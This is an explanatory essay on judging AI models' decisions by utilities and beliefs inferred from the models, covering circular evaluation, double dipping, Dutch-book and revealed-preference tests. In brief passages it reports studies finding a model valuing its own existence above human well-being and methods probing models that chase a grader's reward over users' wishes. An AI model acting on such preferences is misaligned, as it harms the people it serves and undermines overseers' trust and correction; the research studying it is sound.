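# Judging an AI model's decisions by a standard inferred from the model itself

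## What it means to judge a model by its own standard

Evaluations of AI models usually compare a model's answers with a list of correct ones. This works for arithmetic and most factual questions, but it works badly for decisions under uncertainty, where the right choice depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. People weigh mistakes differently, and often nobody has written the weights down. An evaluator can then try to infer them from the AI system under review (the evaluated model). The evaluator uses the model's choices, statements or reported probabilities to work out what it appears to be pursuing, and then scores its decisions against this inferred standard.

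Medical decisions that look purely technical also depend on values. A doctor may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill quickly, but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy on a patient with a suspicious lung lesion. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these cases to show that the probability at which doctors act depends on the harms of treating unnecessarily and of failing to treat. Even for a single disease, according to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, this threshold varies with the weight that individual clinicians and patients give to risks and benefits, and there is no consensus on the best way to determine it. A developer who uses a language model for diagnosis therefore has no agreed threshold to apply. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in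 *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* The model must be trading missed illnesses against false alarms at some rate, but that rate is not visible in any single answer.

### Two verdicts

An evaluation that infers its standard from the model can support the conclusion that the model *decides well by its own standard*, meaning that its choices serve the aims and fit the probabilities the evaluator has attributed to it. This differs from *deciding well*, which means making choices that serve aims people have reason to endorse, given how the world actually is.

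Decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choices, mostly concerns whether an agent chooses well by its own lights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside whether an agent's desires are appropriate and its beliefs reasonable. "Value" in that literature means value according to the agent. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes own-lights tests for AI models but warns that a model can pass all of them with beliefs and aims that "could be terrible".

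*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) gives a clear example of judging models by their own standard. Language models made decisions about contracts that could earn or lose them money, and they also reported how likely they were to succeed. Their decisions were approximately rational given those reported likelihoods. The likelihoods don't have to be accurate for a model to meet this standard. A model that greatly overestimates its chances, and decides accordingly, will meet it even while accepting work it fails at and losing money.

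The weaker verdict is useful mostly for prediction. The philosopher Thoma points out in *Decision Theory* that an evaluator who knows what an agent prefers and what probabilities it assigns can use the theory to forecast its behaviour. For example, a hospital that knows at what probabilities an assistant hands cases to a human can estimate the extra workload, even if it thinks the assistant hands over far too many.

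The same inference can expose aims that nobody intended. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and computed a value scale from the answers. They report cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tests whether a model aims to please whatever grades it. Suppose researchers convince a model that its grader rewards a certain coding style, and the model adopts the style. It may be chasing the reward, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. To distinguish these explanations, the method sets up cases where the grader and the users want opposite things, and checks whose wishes the model's behaviour follows.

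Both uses assume that the model has a stable standard to find. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, treat this stability as a minimum requirement for alignment (getting AI systems to adhere to human values or intentions). If a model's decision flips when someone rewords the case, a few good decisions are little evidence that the next one will be good.

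Deciding whether to delegate to a model requires the stronger verdict. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice for a person who is unsure about an AI agent's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the options open to it. It finds that delegating every kind of problem requires near-perfect agreement in values, but delegating one kind requires much less, because better information or wider options can outweigh a fair amount of disagreement. People use financial advisers for similar reasons, even though they dislike the fees. An own-lights evaluation can provide estimates of what the agent values and believes, which the person needs for this decision. But the benefit of delegating is calculated with the person's utilities, so a model that very consistently pursues the wrong aim might be a worse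 delegate than an inconsistent one.

### Utilities, beliefs and preferences

A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and who is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is assigned 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must be 0.75. Assigning 1 to Amsterdam, 4 to Bangkok and 5 to Cardiff would work equally well, because only the relative distances between the values matter.

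*Expected utility* is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Thoma considers a choice between staying at home, which has a utility of 100, and spending a year on a boat, which has a utility of 200 if the boat is seaworthy and 20 if it is not. If the boat is equally likely to be seaworthy or not, the year on it has an expected utility of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so maximising expected utility means choosing the boat.

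A *belief* here is a probability assigned to some state of the world. If the probability that the boat is seaworthy falls from 50% to 40%, the boat's expected utility drops to 92, so a person whose tastes haven't changed should now stay at home. For an AI model, the evaluator usually has an *elicited belief*, a probability the model reports when asked, which may or may not be the one that guides its choices.

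An agent's *stated preferences* are those it reports when asked, while its *revealed preferences* are those an observer infers from its choices. Mazeika and colleagues elicited stated preferences by asking models which of two states of the world they would prefer. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead made 20 models carry out the task they had picked. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the work was tedious, such as alphabetical sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.

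Philosophers and economists have long disagreed about what the second kind of evidence shows. According to the Stanford entry, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, whereas the revealed preference theory popular among economists identifies preferences with choices or dispositions to choose. The dispute matters more than usual here because it affects whether a choice can be a mistake by the agent's own standard. An agent can choose against a preference that explains its choices, so it makes sense to call such a choice a mistake. But a settled choice can hardly be a mistake by that standard if the preference is just a settled disposition to choose.

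A set of choices or probabilities is *coherent* if it could all come from one utility function, one set of beliefs, or both. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C has incoherent preferences. They would pay a little to trade A for B, then B for C, then C for A, and end up with A again and less money. Probabilities can also be incoherent. Someone who puts 60% on rain and 60% on no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, and another 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it stays dry. They would spend $1.20 and collect $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and Andrews uses a theorem of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti to define coherent probabilities as those against which no Dutch book exists.

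### A diagnostic assistant with known costs

Most of the later argument uses a small invented example. A diagnostic assistant reads a patient's record and can answer "ill", answer "not ill", or defer to a human doctor, the same three actions as in the experiments of Yamin and colleagues. The hospital has assigned a loss of 1 to a false alarm, 4 to a missed illness, 0.5 to a deferral, and 0 to a correct answer. Losses are utilities with the sign reversed, so the best action has the lowest expected loss. The probability that the patient is ill is *p*.

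| Action | Cost if the patient is ill | Cost if the patient is not ill | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ill" | 0 | 1 | 1 − *p* |
| "Not ill" | 4 | 0 | 4*p* |
| Defer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Saying "not ill" beats deferring when 4*p* is less than 0.5, so when *p* is below 0.125. Saying "ill" beats deferring when 1 − *p* is less than 0.5, so when *p* is above 0.5. The best policy is therefore to say "not ill" below 0.125, defer between 0.125 and 0.5, and say "ill" above 0.5. At each boundary, the actions on either side are equally good.

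Clinicians have reasoned this way for decades. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version, by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, which finds the probability at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. A later version, which *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* dates to 1980, has two thresholds. Clinicians leave the patient alone below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and investigate further in between. Here, deferral corresponds to further investigation.

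The thresholds depend on the costs. If a missed illness cost 10 instead of 4, the lower threshold would fall to 0.05. A patient with a 10% chance of illness, whom the assistant was right to call "not ill" under the old costs, should now go to a doctor even though the evidence is the same, because "not ill" has an expected cost of 1 and deferral still costs 0.5. If deferral cost more than 0.8, with the other costs as in the table, the assistant should never defer and should switch from "not ill" to "ill" at 0.2.

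A decision can be correct by an assistant's own standard and wrong by the hospital's. Suppose the assistant has accurate probabilities but its choices minimise a different set of costs, in which a missed illness counts for only 0.5. It never defers, and it says "not ill" for every patient whose probability of illness is at most two thirds. When that probability is 0.6, the expected costs are 0.3 for "not ill", 0.4 for "ill" and 0.5 for deferral, so "not ill" is correct by the assistant's own standard. By the hospital's costs, that answer has an expected cost of 2.4, six times the cost of saying "ill".

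Now take an assistant that has the hospital's costs exactly right but assigns a 0.1 probability of illness to a group of patients of whom 40% are ill. It too outputs "not ill", because at that probability the expected cost is 0.4 per patient, less than the 0.5 cost of deferring. This is also a good decision by the assistant's own standard, even though the actual average cost is 1.6 per patient.

From the outside, these assistants have the same fault of dismissing too many sick people, but they need quite different repairs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar case, in which a medical agent fails to ask a patient follow-up questions. The agent may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or its choices may reflect a preference against bothering the user. An evaluator who sees only the decisions generally can't tell whether a belief or a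 preference explains them.

The verdicts can also disagree in the opposite direction. An assistant might report a 5% chance of illness for every patient but answer "ill" for exactly those who turn out to be ill. All its decisions would be correct, though every "ill" answer would look unreasonable given the 5% chance it reported.

### Choices with noise

So far the assistant always takes the cheapest action. Language models are less tidy, since the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. Evaluators therefore use a *noisy choice rule*, a formula in which better options are chosen more often but not always. The standard one is the softmax, or logit, rule:

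$$\Pr(a) = \frac{e^{-C(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{b} e^{-C(b)/\beta}}$$

Here *C*(*a*) is the expected cost of action *a*, the sum runs over all the available actions, and β sets the amount of noise. The rule approaches always picking the action with the lowest expected cost as β shrinks towards zero, and picking at random as β grows.

For a patient with a 70% chance of illness, "ill" has an expected loss of 0.3 and deferral has an expected loss of 0.5. "Not ill" has an expected loss of 2.8, which makes its probability negligible. With noise of 0.1, "ill" gets a weight of e⁻³, about 0.0498, and deferral gets e⁻⁵, about 0.0067. The assistant therefore says "ill" with probability 0.0498 / (0.0498 + 0.0067), or about 88%. With noise of 0.5, the probability falls to 60% if only those two actions are compared.

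The softmax rule makes mistakes most common where they matter least. At a 52% chance of illness, "ill" is better than deferral by 0.02, and the assistant defers about 45% of the time. At 90%, the gap is 0.4 and it defers less than 2% of the time. This seems a reasonable first guess about how an imperfect decision-maker behaves. Yamin and colleagues show that softmax belongs to a broad family of near-rational choice rules, which also covers agents swayed by influences the observer cannot see and agents reluctant to stray from a default policy.

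Because of the noise, the rule predicts a deferral at 70% about one time in eight, so an evaluator can conclude little from a single one. Deferring at 70% nearly every time is unlikely with these costs and this amount of noise, and suggests that the assistant's costs or probabilities differ from the ones assumed.

So far, the hospital has supplied the costs, which made it possible for the assistant's decisions not to fit them. An evaluator without that list would have to estimate the costs from the assistant's own record, and some set of costs will nearly always fit. An assistant that deferred on every patient would perfectly fit a deferral cost of zero. A forum discussion titled *What are we assuming about utility functions?* repeats the more general point that seemingly anything can be trivially modelled as maximising some utility function. If the costs are estimated from the assistant's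 own decisions, what does it mean to find that those decisions fit them?

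## How a good score can be guaranteed in advance

A good score may mean very little if the evaluation is *circular*, meaning that the way the evaluator obtained the standard guarantees a favourable verdict or makes one more likely. This can happen in three ways. The definition of utility can be so loose that every possible choice counts as the best one. The evaluator can fit the standard to the same choices it then scores. Or a single prompt, conversation or judge can produce both the standard and the decision, so that they agree whether or not the model decides well.

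### By definition

Suppose the diagnostic assistant labels patients "ill" if they arrive on a Tuesday and "not ill" otherwise. Even this policy is optimal under a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever answer the assistant gives for each patient and 0 to any other answer, because the assistant then gets the maximum every time.

The AI researcher Rohin Shah used this construction against the argument that very capable AI systems will look like maximisers of expected utility and will therefore pursue goals in dangerous ways. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* retells his objection while replying to it. The objection begins with the observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function if utility attaches to whole histories, meaning everything the agent has observed and done so far. A creature that only twitches, for example, counts as a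 perfect maximiser of twitching in exactly that pattern. So being able to describe a system as maximising utility doesn't show that it has goals in any ordinary sense or that it decides well.

Yamin and colleagues rule this out in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* by letting utility depend only on the action and the true state of the world (here, whether the patient is ill). With this restriction, the assistant's answers can count against it. Suppose the assistant assigns two patients the same 30% chance of illness. Each answer then has the same expected utility for both patients, so "ill" can't be strictly best for one while "not ill" is strictly best for the other. If an assistant without noise gives those two answers, either it is indifferent between them or the evaluator has the assistant's probabilities wrong.

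The restriction is partly a convention. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that no observation could distinguish an agent that has beliefs about the illness from one whose preferences happen to track the illness through details of the record, and they choose to call what they observe belief.

The restriction still allows one trivial solution. The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* places value only on the final state of the world, and notes that if all final states have the same value, every policy is optimal. Filling the hospital's cost table with zeros would also make every policy optimal. Yamin and colleagues exclude this solution too, by requiring that the gap in expected utility between at least one pair of actions differ from case to case.

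### How finely to describe an outcome

A standard that ignores the rest of the case can unfairly mark down an assistant for taking more care with children, since a missed illness may be worse in a child than in a ninety-year-old. The natural fix is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that "missed illness in a child" is weighted separately.

Decision theory needs this kind of detail anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to buy lemonade or cocoa for the weekend. Lemonade is better on hot days, so "I drink lemonade" has no fixed value, and the outcome has to be described as something like "I drink lemonade in hot weather". If sharing the drink with a friend also matters, the description has to include that too.

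It is hard to know when to stop splitting one outcome into several. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him, and prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly. His preferences run in a circle, yet he seems to have a reason for each. The usual defence is to split "home" into two outcomes, staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and cowardly home, so his preferences no longer form a circle.

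Broome worries that anyone can use the same defence. Filipović illustrates this with Herb, an investor who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb just hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", Herb's preferences are consistent too. If any redescription is allowed, no pattern of choices can count as inconsistent. Similarly, if a language model always picks the option listed first in the prompt, an evaluator who treats "Fiat, listed first" and "Fiat, listed second" as different outcomes will find that the model's preferences are perfectly coherent.

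So there have to be limits on what counts as a difference between outcomes. Broome proposes that two outcomes are distinct only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. This sounds right, but someone has to decide which differences make such a preference rational.

Banning any description that mentions the alternative would deal with Herb, but it is too crude. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) repeats a counterexample from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses one of two fruits and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when the other fruit is the big one. Taking the small apple is polite because it leaves the big one for the host, so a description that captures the guest's reason has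 to mention the alternative.

Mamou would leave the description to the agent. On this view, decision theory assumes that the description contains everything the agent cares about, and a separate theory would have to judge whether the description is acceptable. Filipović replies that Herb does care which shares are next to Fiat, so Herb passes again. The philosopher James Dreier suggested testing redescriptions with choices that nobody could face. For example, if Maurice's redescription is genuine, he should either prefer "home, when the only alternative was Rome" to mountaineering or fail the test. But Herb can give the required answers without becoming any more sensible, and a language model could presumably do the same.

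If an outsider sets the limits, Herb fails, but the outsider needs a theory of which preferences are reasonable. Consistency was attractive because it seemed to make such a theory unnecessary. Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that requirements such as consistency hold in only some domains.

An evaluator has an easier task than a philosopher looking for universal rules, because a hospital can simply decide that a patient's age may change how bad it is to miss an illness and that the day of the week may not. But the hospital has then put some of its own values into a standard that it wanted to take from the assistant. This seems unavoidable. Whether the assistant is "good by its own standard" always depends on which differences the evaluator allowed that standard to reflect.

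### By fitting

Suppose the hospital has settled on its outcome descriptions and wants to infer the penalty the assistant assigns to each outcome. It sets the penalty at 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a false alarm, then estimates the penalties for a missed illness and a deferral from the assistant's record. In that record, the assistant says "not ill" for every patient with up to a 90% chance of illness, defers between 90% and 99%, and says "ill" only above 99%.

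This policy is alarming, but it fits perfectly because a deferral cost of 0.01 and a missed-illness cost of about 0.011 make every one of those decisions optimal. In general, if the assistant switches from "not ill" to deferral at a probability *l* and from deferral to "ill" at a higher probability *u*, a deferral cost of 1 − *u* and a missed-illness cost of (1 − *u*)/*l* will fit. Since both costs can be chosen to match the thresholds, the perfect score gives no information about whether the thresholds are sensible.

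A good score does give a little information about whether the assistant's answers are consistent with each other. An assistant that said "ill" when the probability of illness was 20% and "not ill" when it was 50% would fail, because the first answer makes sense only if a missed illness is at least four times as bad as a false alarm, and the second only if it is no worse. Even this assistant can pass if the evaluator also estimates the amount of noise and treats one of the answers as an accident, since behaviour alone can't separate an agent's preferences from its errors.

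With rankings, it is easy to count how many possible sets of answers a fitted standard could match. Suppose an evaluator asks a model to choose between every pair of options, then looks for a ranking that matches all the answers. Such a ranking exists only if the answers are *transitive*, meaning that whenever the model picks A over B and B over C, it also picks A over C. Three options make three pairs with two possible answers each, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. Three options can be ranked in six ways, and each ranking matches a different one of the eight sets. The other two sets are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. A model that answers at random will therefore appear to have a perfectly consistent ranking six times out of eight.

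This test has low *power*, which is the chance that a test fails a system that lacks the property tested for. Power rises quickly as the evaluator adds options:

| Options | Pairs | Possible sets of answers | Sets that fit a ranking | Power against random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 88% |

With ten options, random answers fit a ranking only about once in ten million attempts. An evaluator can also repeat a small test. Random answers on ten sets of three options, with no option in common, are transitive in every set about 6% of the time.

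A model with slightly noisy answers can fail a test that demands a perfect match, so an evaluator might instead report the share of answers that agree with the best-fitting ranking. That share is much easier to misread, because a model that answers at random can score over 90%. When answers about three options form a circle, reversing any one of them makes them fit a ranking, so random answers agree with their best-fitting ranking 92% of the time on average. With four options, the average is 90%. The same random answers would agree with a ranking the evaluator wrote down beforehand only 50% of the time on average.

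Neuroscientists call this problem double dipping, which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and then to analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues warned about it in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). They looked at 134 brain-imaging papers published in five prestigious journals in 2008 and found that 57 contained at least one such analysis. They didn't conclude that the main claims of all 57 were wrong, since some claims didn't depend on the distorted result and some distortions may have been small.

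The distortion can also be very large. In one demonstration, people in a scanner looked at pictures and judged either whether an object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers first used all the data to select the voxels (small volumes of brain) whose activity differed between conditions. They then learned the activity pattern for each condition from half the data and tried to identify the conditions in the other half. Accuracy was above 90%, compared with 50% for guessing. They got equivalent results when they put random numbers through the same procedure.

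When they chose the voxels without using the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, they could no longer tell which judgement people were making, but could still identify the object's category about 75% of the time.

Splitting the data wasn't enough, because the choice of voxels had already used both halves. An evaluator of AI models could easily make the same mistake by using all the decisions to drop scenarios in which a model's answers look erratic, or to choose the best-fitting of several forms of utility function. The held-out decisions have to be set aside before either step.

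### By shared source

A language model's output depends on what came earlier in the conversation. If the assistant has just said "not ill" and must then report the probability of illness, it may give a low number because that fits its answer. If it must report the probability first, it may base its decision on a number it would never otherwise have used.

Suppose an assistant can't read medical records at all. At the start of each conversation it draws a random number between 0 and 1, reports it as the patient's chance of illness, and applies the hospital's thresholds of 0.125 and 0.5 to it to make its decision. If the evaluator asks for the probability and the decision in the same conversation, they match every time, even though neither depends on the patient's record. If the evaluator asks in separate conversations, the assistant draws two unrelated numbers, and its decision matches its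 reported probability only about 41% of the time.

Yamin and colleagues use separate contexts for this reason, so the model can't see in one conversation what it said in the other. In experiments on people, asking about beliefs can change what participants do afterwards, and they can't be made to forget the question. With a language model, the evaluator can start a new conversation. Using separate conversations adds some noise, because a model that reads a borderline record slightly differently on two occasions will look less consistent than it does within one conversation.

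The evaluator uses separate conversations to remove agreement that arises only because the model could see one answer when it produced the other. The standard still depends on the model, as intended. If the assistant misreads the same line of a record in both conversations, its probability and its decision will both be wrong, but the decision will still be good by the assistant's own standard.

The shared source can also be a judge. Suppose an evaluator has a language model read the assistant's transcripts and describe the assistant's aim, then has the same model judge whether the assistant's decisions serve that aim. Any bias in the judge affects both answers, and the evaluator will see it as agreement. For example, a judge that favors cautious-sounding language may infer that the assistant values caution and then rate it highly for being cautious.

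### Start with a system that ought to fail

Before evaluating a real model, an evaluator should choose a system that ought to fail, run the whole procedure on it, and confirm that it fails. This takes little effort, because the failing system can be a few lines of code. In the brain-imaging demonstration, the random numbers served as the failing system.

Yamin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one of their own tests, which checks whether an assistant's decisions contain information about who is ill that its reported probabilities don't. If they do, the assistant used information that it left out of its report. But an agent that reports random probabilities and acts at random passes, because its actions contain no information about who is ill. An assistant that always defers passes for the same reason. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a second test, which checks whether the decisions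 change as the reported probability changes.

The always-deferring assistant is particularly useful to try, since a deferral cost of zero also fits it perfectly. Because doctors' time isn't free, the hospital might require deferral to cost at least 0.05, where a false alarm costs 1. Deferring is then a mistake for any patient whose chance of illness is above 95%. But the assistant will still pass if the test set contains no such patients and the fitted cost of a missed illness is high enough, so the hospital also has to check which patients the test set includes.

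A test with high power against random answers can have none against another kind of fault. For example, if the evaluator lists every pair in alphabetical order, the model that always picks the first option in the prompt will produce a perfectly consistent ranking from A to Z, however many options there are. Shuffling the order within each pair makes its answers look random, so the test can catch it. It therefore makes sense to check the test's power against systems with the faults the evaluator suspects.

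It also helps to try a system that should pass, such as a simulated assistant with the hospital's costs and a little noise. This checks that the test doesn't fail every system, which would make it as uninformative as a test that every system passes.

An evaluator who sees the results and then changes the procedure can undo all of this. Some decisions therefore have to come before anyone looks at the data:

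- How to describe the outcomes, including which details of a case may change their value.
- What form the utility function may take. This includes which costs the evaluator will estimate, what limits apply to them, and how much noise the choice rule allows.
- What role to give the model. An assistant with instructions to act as a cautious junior doctor may trade off mistakes differently from one with instructions to save the hospital money. Trying several roles and reporting the most coherent one is another form of double dipping.
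- Which decisions to use for estimating the standard and which to keep for scoring. Reworded versions of the same patient's record belong on the same side of the split, since otherwise the evaluator is partly scoring the model on cases that helped to set the standard.

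## Testing whether any consistent standard fits the choices

An evaluator who distrusts fitted standards can instead test whether any utility function or any set of probabilities could have produced all of the assistant's answers, without estimating how bad a missed illness is. If none could, the assistant fails, regardless of what the hospital values or which patients turned out to be ill. If at least one could, the assistant passes, but the evaluator usually can't tell which one produced the answers, because many fit equally well.

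Andrews bases such tests on theorems that list conditions, or *axioms*, that a set of answers meets if and only if some utility function, some set of probabilities or some combination of the two could have produced the answers. Many evaluations check only a condition that is necessary for consistency, such as the probabilities of rain and no rain adding up to 100%, and count how often a model's answers violate it. But a model's answers can pass that check and still be inconsistent, for example if they put rain at 40%, no rain at 60% and heavy rain at 50%. If the answers meet a complete set of axioms, no further test of the same answers can find an inconsistency, though new questions still might.

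The most famous theorems of this kind concern an agent's preferences over every conceivable option, but an evaluator has only a finite list of answers. Andrews therefore picks three results that apply to finite lists.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Suppose a model gives rain a probability of 0.6 and no rain a probability of 0.5. These probabilities allow a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the model money whatever happens. If the model will buy or sell tickets that pay $1 if they win, at prices equal to its probabilities, a bettor can sell it one ticket on each outcome for a total of $1.10 and will have to pay out exactly $1. The bettor's sure profit is 10 cents on two $1 tickets, or 0.05 per unit staked.

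Since de Finetti's theorem equates coherence with the absence of a Dutch book, the largest sure profit can serve as a measure of incoherence. With more events, a computer can search for the best combination of bets:

$$L(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(1_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\bigr)$$

Here *pᵢ* is the probability the model gives to event *Eᵢ*, and *bᵢ* is the bettor's stake on it, which is negative when the bettor sells. The profit on one ticket is 1 − *pᵢ* if the event happens in outcome ω and 0 − *pᵢ* if it doesn't. The bettor chooses stakes to maximize profit in the worst outcome, and the cap on total stakes prevents the bettor from increasing that profit just by making the same bets larger.

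The result also has a meaning apart from betting. The model could become coherent by changing each answer by at most this amount, and no smaller limit would be enough. In the example, changing the answers to 0.55 and 0.45 makes them coherent and moves each by 0.05.

*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applied this test to 15 models with 365,100 queries. The researchers showed a model 60 days of a stock's returns without naming the company, then asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in a certain range. Three cut-offs divided the possible returns into four ranges, which combine into 14 events. The researchers asked each question in a separate session. In one particularly bad case, a model gave 40% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a bettor could buy bets on both, sell a bet on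 the third, and make a sure profit of 0.011 per unit staked.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average profit of 0.002, and the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed 0.199. Rounding could explain at most 0.00005 of profit. By the second reading of the score, logic alone implies that at least one of Mistral's answers to a typical set of 14 questions was wrong by about 20 percentage points. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but the models differed much less in accuracy, presumably because next-day stock returns are so hard to predict.

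Coherence depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. It became less coherent when the prompt named the company, and much less coherent when the prompt also included a news headline. Irrelevant details could make the sure profit ten times larger. A single coherence score for a model is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt.

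The score also depends on the list of events, since adding events can raise the score but never lower it. When Andrews and Sarkar asked about two stocks and then added questions about their joint movements, the average profit rose by 0.0024, more than GPT-OSS-120B's total score on the basic questions. They also compared lists of equal length and found less coherence when the events had richer logical connections. So a model that looks almost coherent on simple questions may not be on the more interconnected questions that real decisions involve.

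However, absurd forecasts can also get a perfect score, because someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Purchases that contradict each other

The second test applies to purchases. Suppose a model spends an income of 10 on two goods. At prices of 2 and 1, it buys 4 units of the first good and 2 of the second, written (4, 2). At prices of 1 and 2, it buys (2, 4).

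| Prices | Cost of (4, 2) | Cost of (2, 4) | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 8 | (4, 2) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | 10 | (2, 4) |

In the first row, the model took (4, 2) when it could have had (2, 4) and kept 2 in change. If it always values having more, it must prefer (4, 2) to (2, 4). By the same reasoning, the second row shows the reverse preference. No utility function can rank each bundle above the other. The model's mistake, if it is one, is to buy more of whichever good is more expensive.

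Contradictions can also arise across a chain of purchases. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, rules out all of them. If a chain of purchases shows that the model likes bundle A at least as much as bundle B, GARP requires that the model never buy B when A would have cost less. By Afriat's theorem, purchases obey GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function that is continuous, rises with quantity and has no increasing returns.

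A single careless purchase can violate GARP, so economists usually also report Afriat's *efficiency index*. The evaluator multiplies every budget by the same number *e*, between 0 and 1, before checking what else the model could have bought. The index is the largest *e* at which no contradiction remains (strictly, the upper limit of such values). In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 out of a budget of 10. It counts as a cheaper alternative only while 10*e* is more than 8, so the contradiction disappears at *e* = 0.8 and the index is 0.8.

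Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, interpret the gap between the index and 1 as the share of the budget that inconsistent choices may waste. Here, if the model had bought each bundle at the other set of prices, it would have got the same goods for 16 instead of 20.

The index can be a perfect 1 even when choices violate GARP, if two bundles cost exactly the same. Suppose the first purchase had been made at prices (1, 1) with an income of 6. Both bundles then cost 6, so buying (4, 2) shows only that the model likes it at least as much as (2, 4). The second purchase still shows a strict preference for (2, 4), which violates GARP. But any cut to the first budget, however small, makes (2, 4) unaffordable and removes the contradiction, so the index is 1. Andrews proves that an evaluator can avoid such ties by drawing prices at random from a continuous range, provided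 the model spends its whole budget and each choice depends only on its own prices and income. The last condition is another reason to use separate conversations.

### One set of beliefs for every bet

A model can have coherent probabilities and make consistent purchases without using those probabilities when it buys. The third test, from the economists Federico Echenique and Kota Saito, covers both together by checking whether one set of beliefs and one utility function for money, in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before, could explain every bet.

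Suppose the two goods are now a ticket that pays $1 if it rains and a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. When rain tickets cost 2 and dry tickets cost 1, the model spends 10 on 4 rain tickets and 2 dry ones. When the prices are swapped, it spends 100 on 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. These purchases obey GARP. The model could have afforded the smaller bundle when it bought the larger one, but the larger one would have cost 80 when it had only 10, so the purchases don't contradict each other about which bundle is better.

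No single belief about the weather explains both purchases. In the first, the model would already have more money if it rained, so an extra dollar would be worth no more to it in rain than in dry weather. It still paid twice as much for rain tickets, which makes sense only if it considers rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. The second purchase makes sense only if it considers dry weather at least twice as likely as rain.

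The full theorem extends this reasoning to any number of purchases and possible outcomes, and a computer can check its condition. Andrews also turns the condition into a score by shrinking the larger payoff in each comparison until the contradiction disappears. The score here is 0.5 because the model bought twice as many of one ticket as of the other both times. A weaker version of the test would accept these two purchases because it allows a dollar to be worth more in some states of the world than in others, as it might be when it rains to someone whose roof leaks.

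Evaluators of decisions would most like to see this test, because a decision depends on both beliefs and aims. As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no one who had run it on a language model.

### Budget tests on language models

The purchase test has a longer record. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 budgets, each with 100 points to divide between two goods. The task had four versions, in which the goods were payoffs from two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each version 100 times. The average efficiency index was between 0.997 and 0.999, compared with 0.963 to 0.985 for people who did the same tasks.

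GPT-3.5 is now an old model, but the study is still useful for its checks. Chen and colleagues used a test of power that the economist Bronars proposed in 1987, which simulates decision-makers who pick a random point on each budget line. Of these, 99.9% broke GARP, so a random chooser could not easily have got the high scores.

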